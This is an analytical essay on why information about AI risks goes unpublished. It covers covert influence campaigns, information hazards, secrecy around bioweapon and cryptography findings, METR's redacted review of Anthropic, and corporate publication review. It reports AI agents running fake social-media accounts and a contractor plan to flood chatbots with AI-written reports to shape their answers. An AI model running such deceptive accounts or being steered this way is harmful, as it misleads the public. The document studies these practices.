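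IRIS (2026), a French foreign-policy institute, lists Viginum's evidence as website metadata, accounts located in Israel and shared posts from a pro-Israel organisation. Viginum separately compared the operation with BlackCore's work, based on its knowledge of Israel's information environment, and said only that the two "could" have features in common. TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections* adds that France asked Israel to help identify the client. In The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026), researchers who followed BlackCore's digital infrastructure describe a course the firm gave to Angolan government employees, which included a supervised influence operation.

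In its August 2026 report, Meta describes an Israeli influence-for-hire network that had worked on the French local elections, the New York mayoral campaign, Angola and Togo. This is very probably the same firm, but Meta does not name it. The report does name two Russian organisations, the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog. The reason for the difference may be politics, or it may be evidence, because the US Justice Department had already tied both Russian organisations to earlier campaigns. Meta has also named Israeli companies before. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Meta and OpenAI had both traced a 2024 campaign about the war in Gaza to Stoic, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv.

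Operators who download an open model avoid AI companies' investigators. The Jerusalem Post summarised a *New York Times* investigation from September 2026 into AI agents that ran fake accounts for Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and two private Israeli firms. One firm, IntelEye, had bought 10,000 accounts and used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 of them. These accounts posted both for and against Israel's prime minister. A co-founder said this was defensive research. American officials supplied some of the information, so they are evidently willing to discuss campaigns by firms in an allied country.

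Another case became public because the United States requires agents of foreign governments to register such work. A small outlet's report, YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), describes papers that contractors for Israel filed with the US Justice Department. One contractor was to influence chatbots' answers. Another ran a think tank that published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days, and ChatGPT and two other assistants have cited the material. The filings mean the work is not fully covert, but someone who asks a chatbot about Gaza will not see them.

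### How observers were lost

The Stanford Internet Observatory ended its election research less than two years after it helped expose the Pentagon's accounts. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, stepped down in November 2023. In June 2024 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Stanford had not renewed a leading researcher's contract and had told other staff to look for new jobs. Stanford denied it was dismantling the group and said work on child safety would continue. It also said that the founding grants were running out and that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling research.

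The US government then closed or cut back its own units:

| Unit | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Closed on 23 December 2024; Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its successor on 16 April 2025 | Congress did not renew its authority; Rubio accused it of censoring Americans |
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025 | More pressing priorities and the risk of political abuse |
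| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would cut it back and move its work elsewhere | Overlap with other offices and past misuse |

The critics had real evidence. In 2020 the Stanford group and its partners flagged thousands of links about the American election to social media companies, which labelled, removed or restricted about a third of them. Many of the posts came from Americans, and critics argued that officials were using universities to suppress speech that the First Amendment bars the government itself from suppressing. The Global Engagement Center had also funded a British group whose ratings warned advertisers away from some conservative American news sites. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed his company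 to censor posts about Covid.

The researchers replied that they had only sent tips and that the platforms made the decisions. In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out a case about government pressure on platforms. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused their injuries, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The critics' argument is strongest against officials and academics who flagged Americans' opinions, and much weaker against analysts who traced fake accounts to Moscow. Politicians could have stopped the flagging of opinions without ending the work on fake accounts.

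The closed government units tracked foreign campaigns and were unlikely to expose the Pentagon's, so the public will probably hear less about Russia, China and Iran, and about as much as before about the United States. That means less reporting overall, but it doesn't necessarily make the record more skewed. The loss at Stanford is different because that group had reported on both foreign and American campaigns. Clemson, the Citizen Lab and Viginum still do such work, but Viginum's job is to protect France, so it examines a campaign in Angola only if the same operators are also active in a French election.

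The remaining observers also have less information. *Unheard Voice* used CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track how Facebook posts spread, and Meta shut it down in August 2024. Fittarelli and colleagues complain that platforms now restrict researchers' access and have cut the teams that remove covert networks. Meta has also moved from quarterly to half-yearly threat reports. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the new schedule to European reporting rules, a reason unrelated to whose campaigns the company finds.

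### What covert campaigns achieve

AI-written propaganda can persuade people in an experiment. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed articles to more than 8,000 Americans. About 24 percent of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read real foreign propaganda and 44 percent of those who read text by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Current models write far better. But the researchers recruited participants to read the articles and asked for their opinions straight afterwards.

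Most real campaigns on record found few readers. The average tweet in the 2022 pro-Western data received 0.49 likes, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, describes the reach of the French election campaign as limited. Few studies measure real effects. In 2023 Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the Russian posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. They found that one percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. This is good evidence, but it covers one campaign on one platform, in a country where people were already hearing plenty about politics from other sources.

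Nobody has established how many Filipinos refused a vaccine because of the Pentagon's posts. An earlier scandal over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos suspicious of vaccines, so the campaign's effect would be hard to isolate. It could still have done serious harm, since even a small rise in refusals can cause deaths during an epidemic.

Likes are also a poor measure when the operators want to reach journalists. Most posts in the Evin Prison campaign drew almost no response, yet its fake video got into the international press. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operators had used invented journalists to place stories in real media, according to The Jerusalem Post. People who read such a story there would not show up in the fake accounts' engagement figures.

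### Why detected campaigns are a misleading sample

Investigators often catch campaigns through operators' mistakes. Some of the 2022 accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which pointed to automation. A Russian operation promoting a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, published an article on Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, but *svetofor* is the Russian word for traffic light. Operators who hire native writers, vary their hours and run an open model on their own machines leave fewer such traces. The record therefore underrepresents them, and the low engagement of detected campaigns may make covert influence look weaker than it is.

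Published cases can also make clumsy operators look more important than they are. OpenAI devoted its whole June 2026 threat report to two Chinese campaigns that it placed in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The company argued that they mattered because they revealed Chinese intentions. It also had a stake in the subject, because one campaign attacked data centres and the other attacked OpenAI. Operators' internal reports can also exaggerate their importance. According to the Israeli news site IsraelInfo, operators in the cases OpenAI disclosed in October used AI most often to deceive their own bosses.

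Even a detected campaign can look small to a company that sees only part of it. Meta counted only about 200 followers for the Burke Institute's Facebook pages and about as many on Instagram. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced the same operators from their ChatGPT accounts to Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but still judged the immediate impact limited.

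The American accounts used much the same techniques as Russian and Iranian ones, with no better results, so greater skill probably doesn't explain why Western campaigns are missing from public reports. Facebook's employees spotted the US military's accounts easily, but the public didn't learn of them for two years. A careless American operator may get a private phone call instead of the takedown notice a Russian one can expect, so the few published American cases are a poor guide to how many others there have been.

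## Withholding because publication could cause harm

Authors sometimes leave out a dangerous use of AI they know about because a reader could copy it. A virologist who finds that a chatbot gives good advice on growing a lethal virus can warn the public, but cannot publish the conversation as proof without passing on the advice. Few people would want the conversation published, but people disagree about how much else should stay private and who should decide.

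### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is the source of the usual terms for information that could cause harm. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ. An idea hazard is a general idea that can enable harm even without the details. Once physicists knew that fission could power a bomb, a capable team could work out much of the rest, and sometimes just knowing that somebody has succeeded is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an idea that is already public. Attackers have to search through countless possible methods for a good one, and a defender who discusses one method at length shortens the search.

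An editor can deal with a data hazard by cutting a paragraph, but an idea hazard may require cutting the finding, and an attention hazard may require not raising the subject. The argument from attention hazards therefore justifies the most silence and is also the hardest to test.

Bostrom uses an example from biology to show how warnings can cause harm. If a country's experts talk mainly about defence against viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. There is some evidence that this happens. In a 1999 memo, which a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, so the warnings made it interested in these weapons without giving it one. They also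 led governments to prepare.

Bostrom argues that each further discussion of an idea makes it more prominent, so one more article on AI and bioweapons could do harm even if everyone has already heard of the subject. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. For example, *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom does not try to estimate how common or serious any of these harms are, so his typology helps an author see what might go wrong but not decide whether to publish.

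Information hazards justify some omissions much better than others. Publishing a method for breaking into a telephone network is equally dangerous whether Russian or American hackers devised it. Fear of imitation can therefore explain why a threat report leaves out the method, but not why it names only one side's hackers. The only information hazard that can explain the one-sided naming is what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, where the information strengthens an opponent, for example by exposing an operation still in progress, which is the usual argument for state secrecy.

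### One publisher is enough

Even a careful researcher has a reason to hesitate to publish when others hold the same information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each able to take a step that affects the others. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

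Suppose ten laboratories independently discover a way to make a virus more dangerous, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 90 percent chance of judging this correctly. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one publishes. If they voted and published only when a majority was in favor, they would make the wrong decision about once in 7,000 cases. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore argue for a principle of conformity, under which each party gives weight to what the others think instead of acting alone.

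The 65 percent figure holds only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all consult the same three experts, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the risk falls towards 10 percent.

When several people can each veto publication, the same arithmetic favours silence. If ten officials each have a veto, and each independently makes the mistake of objecting to a useful report 10 percent of the time, they will block it about 65 percent of the time. This problem affects government documents that need many signatures and company reports that lawyers, security staff and executives must all approve. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to consult others, and it favours silence only where a single party can publish but no single party can prevent publication.

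History does not obviously support the principle either. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede this. Whistleblowers and dissenting scientists also act without the group's consent.

### When publication helps the defenders

Whether silence is right depends on whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. To judge this, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider, among other factors, whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing anyway.

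The maker of a piece of software can often fix a flaw once someone reports it, and criminals are looking for the same flaws. Computer security has therefore developed a tradition of disclosure, usually after a delay for repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe found that people debating AI had borrowed conclusions from this tradition, and they object that what holds for software flaws "cannot be assumed for AI research". Protecting people from a new virus, for example, is harder than updating software, because a vaccine might take months and many people would have to get it.

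One can write the choice as a comparison. Publication is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it enables:

q × s × H > n × (1 − i) × a × h

On the left, H is the harm that attackers would do if nobody published, q is the chance that defenders act on the report, and s is the share of H they would then prevent. On the right, n is the number of would-be attackers who read the report, i is the share of these readers who would have found the method anyway, a is the chance that one of them uses the method in a successful attack, and h is the harm from one such attack.

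Suppose a hypothetical software flaw would cause $100 million of damage. If there is a 50 percent chance that defenders respond to a published report, and they would avert 40 percent of the damage, publication prevents an expected $20 million of harm. Suppose also that 50 attackers read the report, 80 percent of them would have found the flaw anyway, and each of the others has a 2 percent chance of doing $40 million of damage. Publication then enables an expected $8 million of harm, less than it prevents. If only 20 percent of the attackers would have found the flaw anyway, the harm enabled rises to $32 million, and publication does more harm than good. The same is true with the original 80 percent if there is no good defence and defenders would avert only 5 percent of the damage, because publication then prevents only $2.5 million of harm.

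Companies can estimate q and s for software from how quickly customers installed earlier patches. Estimates of how many attackers will read a report, and what share of them would have found the method without it, are mostly guesses. That share grows as other people make the same discovery, which is a reason to delay publication rather than withhold the report permanently.

An author is likely to estimate H from published incidents, which are incomplete in the same ways as threat reports. If public reports rarely mention victims of a certain kind of attack, H will look small and the author will too easily conclude that a warning is not worth the risk, so earlier omissions can lead to further withholding.

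### Warnings about biological weapons

The case for withholding details is strongest in biology, where readers also have the most trouble judging what they are told. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In the company's own trial, people drafting plans to acquire a weapon scored 63 percent on average with the model's help and 25 percent with only the internet.

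An earlier experiment found no such effect. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation reported that attack plans made by teams with a language model showed no statistically significant gain in workability over those made by teams with only the internet. The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested a much newer model on a different task. Neither experiment shows whether an amateur could carry out the laboratory work.

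A sceptic who wanted to check Anthropic's result would ask for the plans, the questions and the grading key. Those are data hazards, because a key that separates good plans from bad ones would help anyone trying to write a good one. The sceptic would also need to know the number of participants, their training, the time they had and how far the graders agreed. These facts would not help anyone grow a virus, so a company that withholds them needs a reason other than biosecurity.

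A true warning is much less persuasive when the evidence for it is secret. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model gives amateurs substantial help. Suppose also that the company would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the model did give such help and 60 percent of the time if it did not, because excessive caution does it little harm and a dangerous product sounds powerful. The warning should then raise the legislator's estimate only to 27 percent. If outsiders could check the evidence, so that a false warning would get through only 10 percent of the time, the same warning should raise the estimate to 69 percent. A company that is telling the truth therefore has a reason to find a way for others to check its evidence.

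A company's claim that its model is safe has the same weakness if it rests on secret biological tests, because readers have to take the company's word for it. Governments can add intelligence about who is trying to get biological weapons, but outsiders are even less able to check it.

### Mythos Preview and the encryption findings

For software, companies can often withhold the means for now and publish the result later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, only to selected organisations that maintain or defend important software. The company wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions well, since repairs were possible. Outsiders could not repeat the company's tests, but a program's maintainers can confirm a flaw in it themselves. Anthropic also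 decided who counted as a defender, and outsiders could not easily review that decision.

Mythos Preview also produced a result that Anthropic disclosed openly. In July 2026 the company reported a weakness in HAWK, a method of signing digital documents meant to withstand future quantum computers. The model found it in about 60 hours with little human help. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding a secret key in the smallest test version used to take about 2^64 operations and now takes about 2^38, some 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from a US government selection process. Because HAWK was still a candidate, defenders could drop it. Mathematicians could also verify the attack without trusting Anthropic.

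In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and factor the keys with fewer resources. RSA is a widely used form of encryption, and some organisations still use this older version with short keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits and longer remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one forgery takes four billion queries and that computing costs fell by a factor of 3.5. An attacker who could send 1,000 queries a second to a signing device would need about 46 days.

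The owner of an old device can act on this without the mathematics, by replacing short keys with longer ones. A bank's security officer can also rank the threat, since a monitoring system should notice 46 days of constant queries. But a cryptographer needs the method to judge whether the same idea might extend to longer keys. Fixing a system therefore takes much less detail than checking the result.

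A few weeks later, the public had a warning with almost no detail. In October, Birch had noted that cryptography was absent from OpenAI's list of 376 mathematical papers. By the end of November, there were rumours that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects much of the internet. Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) reports that Germany's information security agency was examining the claim. According to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he trusted what he had heard but had not seen the work, and wrote that the breakthrough he knew about posed no imminent danger to any encryption now in use.

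*Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that US agencies confirmed on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name any algorithm. Nobody has shown publicly that 2048-bit RSA is broken.

If the agencies had named the algorithm, every capable attacker might have started working on it before defenders could replace it. But the agencies had already created an idea hazard by confirming that AI had found a weakness, and without the name, a hospital that wanted to protect its records could not tell which system to replace. Meanwhile, scammers were selling "quantum-proof wallets" to worried cryptocurrency owners. These harms may be acceptable for a few weeks, but the longer the agencies withhold the name, the more attackers will have found the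 weakness for themselves.

Twenty-one cryptographers launched a review group on 29 November to advise on how to disclose such discoveries. This is close to what the principle of conformity recommends, because companies can consult people who understand the danger but do not work for them. The group had not published its first statement by the end of the month. It will be most useful if it explains how it weighs the two sides as well as what it decides.

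### The evidence Anthropic redacted

In the most contested case of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, included about fifteen interviews, and was done without payment from Anthropic, though METR accepted free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

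METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it told the evaluators that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

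Readers still have the benchmark scores, which METR calculates have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Someone with only this evidence could believe that almost nothing had changed or that the pace of progress had nearly tripled. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as hinting that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

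METR handled the redactions unusually well. It had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Because METR makes such a statement each time, readers could see that the November redactions were unusually severe.

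The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differ. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

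Publishing the missing caveat probably would not have helped another developer, because it describes no method and the public sentence had already given rivals a rough figure. Someone may have innocently dropped the uncertainty while shortening the estimate. Even so, readers who cared about the threshold needed to know that the company thought it might be past a factor of two.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

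Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private: some of it could be useful to malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. The company's stated reason for the November redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, falls somewhere between the two. Withholding such information protects Anthropic's business from competitors and, if faster progress is itself dangerous, also protects the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", so the company did not invent this worry to defend the redactions. But a company that cared only about its lead could have given the same reason and redacted the same passages.

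A company may honestly have both reasons for withholding information. Outsiders cannot see its motives, but they can look for situations in which the two reasons would lead to different behaviour. The safety reason should be weaker when the reader is neither an attacker nor a competitor. In one such case, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November 2026 for the full METR report or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

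Anthropic refused to release the redacted material in a METR report. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, called the material "highly commercially sensitive" in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and said it could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and described this as a trade-off. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons not to publish the report do not justify withholding it from a committee.

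Byrne's reasoning is right, but each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and a parliamentary office may be easier to break into than an AI company. If Anthropic lets the committee members read the report in a secure room, its stated reason will look more credible. Committee members do not train rival models, so if Anthropic refuses that too, it will need to explain what danger remains.

Timing is another test of whether a company is withholding information for safety. Once users have installed the fix for a software flaw, there is no longer a safety reason to hide the flaw. If the company still withholds the details a year later, it probably has another reason. A firm also undermines its own argument if it describes its training methods in detail when they make a product look impressive, but calls the same kind of detail dangerous in a safety report. Firms have many other business reasons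 for silence, but they rarely claim that those protect the public.

### Between full publication and silence

An author who should not publish everything can usually publish something. The options differ in how much they let the public verify:

| Option | What the public can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Everything, once the delay ends | Until then, the whole claim |
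| Aggregate figures | Trends, and agreement with other sources | The individual cases and how someone sorted them |
| A reason for each redaction | Whether the reasons are specific and consistent | That each hidden passage matches its reason |
| Review by outsiders | Who looked, what access they had and whether they agree | The evidence itself |

Delaying publication works best for flaws that somebody can fix, and the delay needs an end date, or the silence can continue indefinitely. A company can make the delay more credible by publishing a hash of the withheld document, a short code calculated from the text that does not reveal it. If the company publishes the hash in March and the document in September, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the same text, including any predictions of danger, by March.

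Aggregate figures are useful when a single example would expose a method or a victim. They would have helped little with METR's redactions, because a company's competitors may want the aggregate itself, such as the growth in its training efficiency. Aggregates can also mislead when one category covers very different events.

A company can usually give a reason for each redaction with little effort and without revealing what it withheld. "Would help someone make a pathogen" and "would reveal our computing budget" are both informative reasons that keep the details secret. METR notes that some of its redactions are hard even to describe without disclosing the secret, so a few reasons would have to stay vague. If nearly all of them were vague, readers could suspect the company of withholding more than it needed to.

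Review by outsiders gets closest to the evidence, but it depends heavily on the terms of access. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, which worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Brinsa also quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Reviewers can also be short of time. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute had not been able to verify that the final version of the safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A reader who sees only that the institute tested the model might easily assume that it had verified them.

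Reviewers who have read both the private and public versions of a report could also sort the redacted passages by whether they would help an attacker, a competitor or neither, and publish the three totals. This would show outsiders how much of the withholding is related to safety without revealing any secrets. Reviewers have mostly not addressed why material is withheld. METR has compared private and public versions of Anthropic's reports since 2025, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence, it did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

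## Reputation, business interest and funding

An organisation can come to avoid a subject without anyone forbidding it. Suppose an economist at an AI company wants to measure how often analysts at a government agency accept a chatbot's mistakes. Her manager asks which product the study would improve. The sales staff don't want to ask the agency, an important customer, for the data. If she finishes the study anyway, lawyers and press officers each request changes, and the paper appears a year late or not at all. She proposes an easier topic the next time, and a new colleague who watched this never raises the subject.

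AI risk research can go unpublished without anyone ordering it, and everyone involved can have a defensible reason. Some causes are much easier to see from outside than others. Review before publication produces drafts and emails, and annoyed authors talk to reporters. A manager's choice of projects leaves less evidence, and a researcher's self-censorship leaves none. The public cases are therefore mostly about review, even if the other two causes keep more research from being published.

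### What AI companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It identifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of the 1,178, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

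The researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "oversight". They then used a language model to check whether each paper concerned safety or reliability, and a model to sort those that did into eight categories. Their paper gives no error rate for this sorting and is inconsistent about which model did it. For most of the analysis, they divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers of all kinds and the universities 3,578.

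The companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent at the universities. The companies' work concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Most of it dealt with models before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Only four papers in the database addressed moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both to control their products.

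The researchers also searched for subjects where deployed AI could do serious harm. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4 and 6 percent of the totals, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The figures by topic suggest a narrower conclusion. The last two columns show the number of papers on each topic per 1,000 published:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University rate | Company rate |
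|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion and other behavioural effects | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The companies published at a clearly lower rate than the universities on only three topics: medicine, misinformation and finance. Across the other five topics, they published about 29 papers per 1,000, compared with about 22 for the universities. They wrote about accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, at twice the universities' rate. Both groups neglected most of these topics.

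The gap in medicine may have an innocent explanation, since several of the universities have hospitals and the search terms included "hospital" and "clinician". The gap in misinformation is harder to explain innocently. The companies hold the best records of how people use their models to deceive, yet they produced only eight papers on the subject, while the universities produced 53. However, the count excludes system cards, where companies report many of their tests for misuse, and a search of titles and abstracts will miss some papers.

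Academic researchers also focus on models before release. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with deployed systems. The estimates ranged from 15 to 35 percent and were roughly the same for companies and universities. Their reasons may differ, since academics may lack the data, while companies may fear what their own data shows.

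The companies' choices matter more than one would expect from their number of papers, because other researchers cite a company paper 78 times on average and a university paper 22 times. But the study doesn't measure whether companies avoid military or intelligence uses. None of its eight categories or eight search topics covers them, so a paper on targeting software would have been counted under another heading.

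### What a low count says about motive

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. Companies have commercial reasons not to publicise harm from their products, and many of their researchers belong to a tradition that worries most about future AI escaping human control. These motives are very different, but either would lead to much the same list of papers. A lawyer who fears a lawsuit and a scientist who believes rogue AI is the greatest danger would both prefer a paper on alignment to one on addictive chatbots.

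A low publication count means that readers can learn little about a subject from that source. It doesn't show whether anyone proposed a study, whether a manager turned it down, or whether a finished paper was never published. Only the last of these is clearly selective silence, and even a finished paper may be unpublished because it was bad.

To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know which studies a company started. Kyle Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, compares AI companies with drug companies, which for decades did not publish failed clinical trials until reforms forced them to disclose more. AI companies could list studies of their products' effects when they begin and later report what became of each. Outsiders could then count the studies that were abandoned or never published, although a register would still miss those that nobody dared to propose.

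### Publication review at Google

Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes the best-documented case of review, a new "sensitive topics" procedure that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race or gender. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Reuters had internal communications as well as interviews, so the evidence doesn't depend on the memory of disgruntled staff.

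A better-known dispute that year is a less clear example. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's team on AI ethics, said the company fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on how AI that imitates human language could hurt some groups. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Its research chief, Jeff Dean, objected that the paper discussed possible harms without discussing efforts under way to address them. He also said Google supported ethics research and was improving its review process. Dave, Dastin and Russell report that Reuters could not confirm whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

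An ordinary academic reviewer might make Dean's objection but can't stop an author from taking the paper to another journal. An employer can, and an author who wants to publish anyway may have to resign.

Seven current and former scientists told the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises their account of stricter vetting intended to protect the company's lead. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

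An embargo on a new technique protects a product, as a trade secret would. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the scientists, the company also held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Publishing the first kind of paper would embarrass Google, but self-interest would seem to favour publishing the second, since it would embarrass a competitor. Perhaps managers feared that OpenAI would respond by doing the same to them. If such restraint is common, readers can't rely on rivals to reveal each other's faults.

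Publication counts give these accounts only weak support. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output fell more steeply between 2023 and 2024 than that of any other organization they studied except Meta, for which their data are incomplete. But output also fell at Microsoft and at three of the six universities, so some of the decline must have another cause.

Google has also changed what its researchers work on. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 *Financial Times* analysis that found most of the original authors on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had moved to other work within a year. A company that assigns scientists to products has fewer potentially embarrassing papers to review.

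### Complaints about OpenAI's research

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he explains that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He considers some constraints reasonable and had helped write several versions of the rules, but for him the constraints had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, because it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation when you work closely with its people every day. Reviewers can't detect that kind of bias by comparing drafts, because the author leaves the material out from the start.

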